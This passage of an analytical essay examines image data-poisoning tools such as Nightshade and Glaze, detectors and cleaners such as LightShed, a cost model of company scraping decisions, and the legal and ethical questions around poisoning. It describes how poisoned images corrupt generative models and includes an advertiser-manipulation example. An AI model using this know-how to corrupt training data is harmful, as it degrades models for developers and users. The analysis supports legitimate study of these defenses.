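Owners gain most from licensing, but the money may not reach the artist. Platforms that host users' work already license it to AI firms or train their own models on it, according to *Training AI on User-Generated Content* in the Texas Law Review. A company can also stop scraping without paying anyone. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* points out that it could use older datasets or video frames, which neither Glaze nor Nightshade can protect.

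Licensing data doesn't remove poison from it, either. An artist who sells directly can supply the unaltered originals, but a company that licenses a platform's whole archive gets whatever users uploaded. It would then have to screen data it had paid for, which makes licensing less attractive.

If the company discards poisoned images, they stay out of training, as an opt-out was supposed to ensure, but their owners earn no income. Shan counted this as a success, telling Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade*, "In some sense, we also win in those cases". The company loses only the discarded images. *Data Leverage* (2020), which examines how the public can put pressure on technology companies, treats poison that a company can detect and delete as equivalent to a data strike. A small strike rarely does much harm, because a model with plenty of training data performs almost as well when a few people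 withhold theirs.

If the company removes the poison from the images, it can still train on all of them. The owners have used computing time and accepted visible flaws without keeping their work out of the training set. They are no better off if the company receives so little poison that it never needs to respond.

### The developers' case

Shan and colleagues argue that a company can't safely ignore even a small amount of poison, since about 100 poisoned images corrupted a model's output for a concept in their tests. Deleting those images from the dataset doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them, so the company has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. To prevent the damage, it has to screen every image, because people repost pictures and poisoned ones could turn up anywhere.

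A company that finds cleaning and filtering scraped data too expensive or too uncertain might prefer to pay for image rights. Zhao told Scientific American that poisoning could in theory make those rights the more attractive option. Even if poisoned pictures are rare, a company may choose to pay because it fears that a few hundred of them could spoil its model's images of something customers often ask for, and that it would find out late.

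Shan and colleagues also argue that a company with a good detector would be giving owners a "do-not-train" filter, with the perturbation marking images whose owners object. Unlike robots.txt or metadata, the perturbation is part of the image itself. The developers say it survives cropping, compression and screenshots (MediaNama, 2024), although their main published tests don't check this. A company that ignores this marker also risks damaging its model, a technical risk that ordinary notices don't carry.

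The argument that poisoning deters scraping depends on companies being able to detect the poison but not remove it. In The Week, one of Nightshade's creators compared the tool to putting hot sauce in a lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. A company that detects a poisoned image will leave it alone, as its owner wants, unless the company can remove the poison.

The University of Chicago guide's advice not to label pictures as "Nightshaded" also fits awkwardly with the marker argument. If artists benefit when companies filter out their pictures, a label would achieve that more reliably than hoping the company has a detector. The poison would still serve a purpose, because companies could easily ignore a label with no poison behind it. Labeling probably suits artists who mainly want to stay out of training sets, but not those who want to make scraping risky.

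### The critics' case

Screening takes a company far less computer time than poisoning takes artists. The developers say poisoning a picture takes 20 minutes on a computer without a suitable graphics card, so 10,000 artists who each poisoned 30 pictures on such computers would need 100,000 hours in total. By the earlier estimate, a company could screen 600 million pictures, including all of theirs, in about 1,700 GPU hours. The company also has to build the detector only once for each version of the poison, while artists have to process every new picture.

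Cleaning undermines the marker argument more directly. Once a program like LightShed has made a picture "usable again", as the University of Cambridge put it, a company has no technical reason to leave the picture out of its training data, and the company's next copy contains no sign of the owner's objection.

Artists may also take more risks because they feel protected. The LightShed team wrote in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that the tools offer "only a false sense of protection", and Brown Political Review describes artists who treat that protection as permanent. Some artists had responded to AI by posting less work or smaller files. If Nightshade persuades them to post everything at full size again and companies clean the images, those companies will have more and better data than if the tool had never existed.

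No one seems to have measured whether this happens. Posting more isn't necessarily a mistake, since artists need clients to see their work. Scientific American notes that a paywall or login page can keep scrapers out but also shrinks the audience.

### A simple cost model

A small calculation helps to show when poison could change a company's decision. It is an illustration, and several of the numbers are guesses. Let v be the value of a clean image to the company, s the cost of screening an image, q the share of images that are poisoned, r the share of poisoned images that the screening catches, and d the damage from each one it misses. If the company discards what it catches and never discards a clean image by mistake, scraping pays as long as

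(1 − q)v > s + q(1 − r)d

The left side is the value of the clean images, averaged over everything scraped. The right side is the cost of screening plus the damage from the poison that gets through.

Suppose a clean image is worth 1 cent and screening an image costs 0.01 cents, near the top of the range estimated earlier for LightShed. Suppose also that 12,500 poisoned pictures of dragons waste a training run worth $600,000, the estimated cost of the first Stable Diffusion. The damage is then $48 per poisoned picture.

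The table applies these numbers to a million images from two sources. One is a broad web crawl with 20 poisoned images per million, about the rate if 12,500 of 600 million images were poisoned. The other is a hypothetical artists' site where 60% of the images are poisoned. The detection rates are the published figures for general filters (47%) and LightShed (99.98%).

| Source and response | Value of usable images | Screening and damage | Gain or loss |
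|---|---|---|---|
| Broad crawl, no screening | $10,000 | $1,000 | +$9,000 |
| Broad crawl, discard with r = 47% | $10,000 | $630 | +$9,370 |
| Broad crawl, discard with r = 99.98% | $10,000 | $100 | +$9,900 |
| Artists' site, discard with r = 47% | $4,000 | $15.9 million | −$15.9 million |
| Artists' site, discard with r = 99.98% | $4,000 | $6,100 | −$2,100 |
| Artists' site, clean with r = 99.98% | $10,000 | $6,100 | +$3,900 |

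Poisoned images are too rare in the broad crawl to deter scraping, even if the company has no filter. With 20 poisoned images in a million, the other 999,980 are worth far more to the company than the damage the poison does.

On the artists' site, whether scraping pays depends heavily on the detection rate. It does not pay with a filter that catches 47% of the poison. Discarding the detected images pays only if the detector catches about 99.987%, slightly more than LightShed does. Cleaning them instead makes scraping pay because it adds the value of the recovered images, qrv, to the left side. The table is based on the assumptions that a cleaned image is worth as much as an untouched one and that removing the poison costs almost nothing extra. The margin is thin, since discarding would also pay if each missed image did $25 of damage instead of $50.

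The same numbers give the most that a company would pay for a license instead of scraping. If licensed and scraped images are equally useful, a license is the better deal only if it costs less per image than

qv + s + q(1 − r)d

For the broad crawl, this is about 0.06 cents with the 47% filter and 0.01 cents with LightShed. On the artists' site, a company with the weak filter would give up scraping, but it wouldn't pay more than the 1 cent an image is worth to it, so an illustrator with 30 pictures would earn at most 30 cents. Distinctive art may be worth much more to a company than an average web image, but the company would then also accept more risk to scrape it.

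The weakest assumption is that damage rises in proportion to the number of missed images. A handful may do nothing, a few hundred more may corrupt a concept, and any beyond that add little. A company can also return to a saved version of its model, so a loss of $15.9 million from a million images is unrealistic. Another assumption is that the company knows its detection rate, but it can't count the poison it misses. Fear of a new version of the poison that its detector can't catch could deter it more than the averages suggest, which is probably the best reply to the critics.

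Companies also had other reasons to license images. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* reports that Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images promised to cover customers' legal costs only for image generators trained on pictures they had the right to use. Shan told Keegan that lawsuits had made companies more careful, but expected them to keep scraping because a model can't rely on data from 2023 forever. Nightshade might tip the decision toward licensing where legal risk had already made it close, but on these numbers it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

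### Why owners may leave poisoning to each other

If poison damages a model or scares a company into buying licenses, every owner benefits, including those who never used Nightshade, but the burden falls on the artists who do use it. An artist who poisoned 30 of the 12,500 pictures of dragons would contribute only about 0.24% of the total. Anyone who only wants the result is therefore better off letting others run the program. This is less of a problem for Glaze, which protects its user's own style.

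Large owners have more reason to poison their images. Disney would capture most of the benefit of poisoning "Cinderella", one of Shan and colleagues' examples, while no single illustrator has that kind of stake in "dragon". According to *Data Leverage*, sophisticated poisoning also needs close coordination, and people with technical skills and spare time are best placed to do it. The Nightshade app removes much of the need for skill, but users still need time.

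The incentive is quite different if companies discard poisoned images. Artists can then keep their own pictures out of training by poisoning them, even if no one else does, while unaltered pictures are still used. This works only if the company checks for poison and chooses to discard the images rather than clean them.

A platform could also solve the problem by automatically treating every upload, so that no artist would have to decide whether to contribute. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the fashion photographer Jingna Zhang, who founded the art platform Cara, planned to build both Glaze and Nightshade into it, and Brown Political Review says that Glaze is now part of the site. But the more uniformly a site poisons its pictures, the easier it is to recognize as a source of poisoned images.

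### Whether companies can avoid poisoned sites

Shan told Keegan that the group had designed the poison so that good and bad data on artists' websites would be hard to separate. But a company willing to skip the whole site doesn't have to separate them, and it is much easier to judge a site than an individual picture.

The general filters described earlier caught 47% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. They are too inaccurate to pick out individual poisoned pictures from a large crawl, but they could help a company identify heavily poisoned sites. If 60% of a site's pictures were poisoned, such a filter would flag about 32% of them, compared with 10% on a clean site, and a sample of 100 pictures would usually reveal the difference. If only 10% were poisoned, the filter would flag nearly 14%, and the company might need to sample about 1,000. Art may trigger these filters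 more often than ordinary photos do, so a fair baseline would be art sites with little poison.

If a company skipped a heavily poisoned site, owners there who want to stay out of training data would benefit, including those who hadn't poisoned their own images. Skipping the site would not protect copies that fans reposted elsewhere. It also would not help the one artist in a thousand who uses Nightshade on a general platform, because the company would have no reason to skip that platform.

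A site owner who mainly wants to keep crawlers away can also use a tool that detects them when they visit. Kudurru, from the company Spawning, tracks scrapers' IP addresses and either blocks them or sends back something else, such as a picture of a raised middle finger, according to Michigan Public. Human visitors get the unaltered art, but so does any scraper that Kudurru fails to recognize.

### Liability for posting poisoned images

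MediaNama reports that some critics called Nightshade "tantamount to a cyberattack". No court appears to have ruled on the question. In the United States, the most relevant statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a system. Violations can lead to prosecution or a private lawsuit.

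In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) applied the Act to poisoning in general. They thought an attack on a healthcare dataset that sharply changed the doses for a tenth of patients could plausibly violate it. They were less sure about systems with open-ended purposes, where it is hard to say when an innocent input becomes malicious or when the system counts as damaged. Image generators seem to be systems of this kind.

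*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) goes further, concluding that poisoning is likely a prima facie violation, meaning that the basic elements are present and the defendant would need an answer to them. But this conclusion concerns a user who feeds bad data to an online service that learns from its users, as trolls did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

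A successful claim against an ordinary artist for damaging a company's model with a poisoned picture on a personal website seems unlikely, though not impossible. The company's crawler requests the file, the server sends it as it would to any visitor, and the artist may never have heard of the company. Intent would also be disputed, because some artists hope to damage a model while others only want companies to leave their pictures alone. The company would have to connect the damage to particular images, although each contributes very little, and describe its own scraping in court. Someone who uploaded thousands of poisoned images to a shared dataset to sabotage a named company would run a greater legal risk.

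The Act's separate ban on unauthorized access seems a poor fit for poisoning, since the artist never enters the company's computers. The 2020 analysis predicted that the Supreme Court would read that ban narrowly, which it did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Stuff suggests that interfering with a model would probably breach AI companies' terms of service, but an artist who doesn't use the service has generally not agreed to them.

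Stuff also mentions British computer misuse law. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, recklessness about impairing a computer can be enough for an offense, so an artist who didn't actively want the damage might have a weaker defense than in the United States. The act must still be unauthorized, and the person must know that it is. It isn't obvious that artists who alter their own pictures on their own websites meet those conditions.

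Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, is little more certain. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2018 that US courts had no industry standard for responsible machine learning against which to judge a failure. Such a standard would matter if a customer suffered a loss because of a poisoned model and sued the company that trained it. As the poison and its detectors become more widely known, a company may find it harder to argue that it had no reason to screen scraped images. The European Union's AI Act already requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which ordinary image generators usually are not.

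Not all lawyers see poisoning as an attack. Bick (2024), writing in a US legal newsletter, calls it a "novel legal self-help technique", although the technique Bick describes involves modifying an AI algorithm, which doesn't quite match Nightshade. *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (Yacura, 2024), on the Fordham law journal's blog, defends the tools as a stopgap because OpenAI's opt-out form removes images only from future datasets. In Canada, *Protective Poison*, from UBC's Allard School of Law, considers whether distorting a model's output could harm the company's honor and reputation, which copyright law protects for human authors, and concludes that AI models currently have no such rights.

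### Whether removing the poison is illegal

Artists might hope that the law forbids companies to remove the poison from their pictures. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office divides these locks into access controls, such as the password on a streaming service, and copy controls, which protect rights such as reproduction.

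Nightshade is almost certainly not an access control. Under the definition quoted in Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025), an access control must require some information, process or treatment before anyone can gain access to the work, but a poisoned picture opens in any browser. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* cites *Hattler v. Ashton*, a 2017 ruling by a federal court in California that access controls do not include technologies that let people see a work but restrict copying. Litigants have been arguing over the same distinction for YouTube, which lets anyone watch a video but, unlike Nightshade, restricts downloads.

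The argument that poison is a copy control is a little stronger. The text reproduced in Duke Law School's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen* defines circumvention to include "removing" or "otherwise impairing" a protective measure, which fits cleaning a poisoned image. But the measure must, in its ordinary operation, prevent, restrict or limit the exercise of a copyright owner's right. A crawler can still copy a poisoned image perfectly. The poison only makes the copy less useful for training, and the parties to US copyright lawsuits still dispute when training requires permission.

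*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) doubts that AI companies can bring a related claim under section 1201 against people who bypass the safety guardrails on their models, in part because a model's output generally has no copyright to protect. That reason wouldn't apply to artists, whose pictures are copyrighted.

The argument that Nightshade is a copy control currently gives artists little to rely on. Even if a court accepted it, US law does not prohibit circumventing a copy control, as the Copyright Office explains, although what someone does with the work afterwards may infringe copyright. The law does ban making and supplying circumvention tools. A company that wrote its own cleaning program might count as a maker, and anyone who released one to the public would face a greater legal risk.

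### Harm to small developers and users

The companies with the most money will usually deal with poison most easily. Suppose a detector costs $50,000 to build and maintain. A company with 600 million images would pay less than 0.01 cents per image, while a university group with 100,000 images would pay 50 cents per image. If poisoning became widespread, it could therefore burden hobbyists and academic laboratories more than the companies that artists most object to. A free public detector would remove most of this disadvantage, but it would also help the large companies.

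Small developers who scrape art without permission are not bystanders, because they do what large developers do. People who did nothing wrong have a fairer complaint. They include a developer who obeys every opt-out but picks up a poisoned picture that a fan reposted, and a paying customer who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat. *Data Leverage* notes that poisoning generally has to worsen other users' experience to hurt the company. Shan acknowledged to Keegan that there might be "some collateral damage" but thought it worthwhile, given how little power artists have.

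That trade-off depends on what the model is for. If an image model draws a cat instead of a dog, the error is obvious and usually harmless. Stuff worries more about people who trust AI systems too much and may not notice when poisoning makes the answers worse, though this concern applies more to text than to images. The same technique could also serve purposes unrelated to protecting art. Keegan mentions an example from Shan and colleagues in which an advertiser poisons training data so that a model asked for "luxury cars" draws Teslas. Shan compared this risk to that of digital rights management, which protects copyright but has also led to many abuses.

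### Poisoning as civil disobedience

In the Stuff article, Monash University academics argue that poisoning can be justified even if it turns out to be unlawful. Philosophers have long accepted that people may break the law to oppose serious injustice that the legal system allows, and the academics quote John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". They think poisoning may be justified on these grounds if governments let AI companies override people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work.

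Rawls's account of civil disobedience fits Nightshade poorly. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described civil disobedience as a public act, addressed to the community's sense of justice, by people who accept the legal consequences. Nightshade works best when nobody knows which pictures contain it. An artist who announced every poisoned picture would come closer to Rawls's idea but, by the developers' account, would also defeat the poison. The article's other comparison, with workers' sabotage, seems more accurate. According to *Data Leverage*, whether people see poisoning as political dissent or as sabotage depends on the society and the details of the case.

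The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, compares data poisoning to an earlier defense, the make-up patterns that artists devised to defeat facial recognition. Such make-up protects only the wearer and leaves the system working for everyone else. Glaze is fairly similar. Nightshade is harder to defend on the same grounds because it is meant to affect what other people get from the model.

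The moral case for poisoning is strongest when a company has ignored a clear refusal, because the artist has already tried asking and the company can avoid all harm by leaving the pictures alone. The case is weaker against a company that would have respected an opt-out the artist never posted. Artists who use Nightshade would therefore do well to opt out openly too, even if they doubt that companies will respect it.
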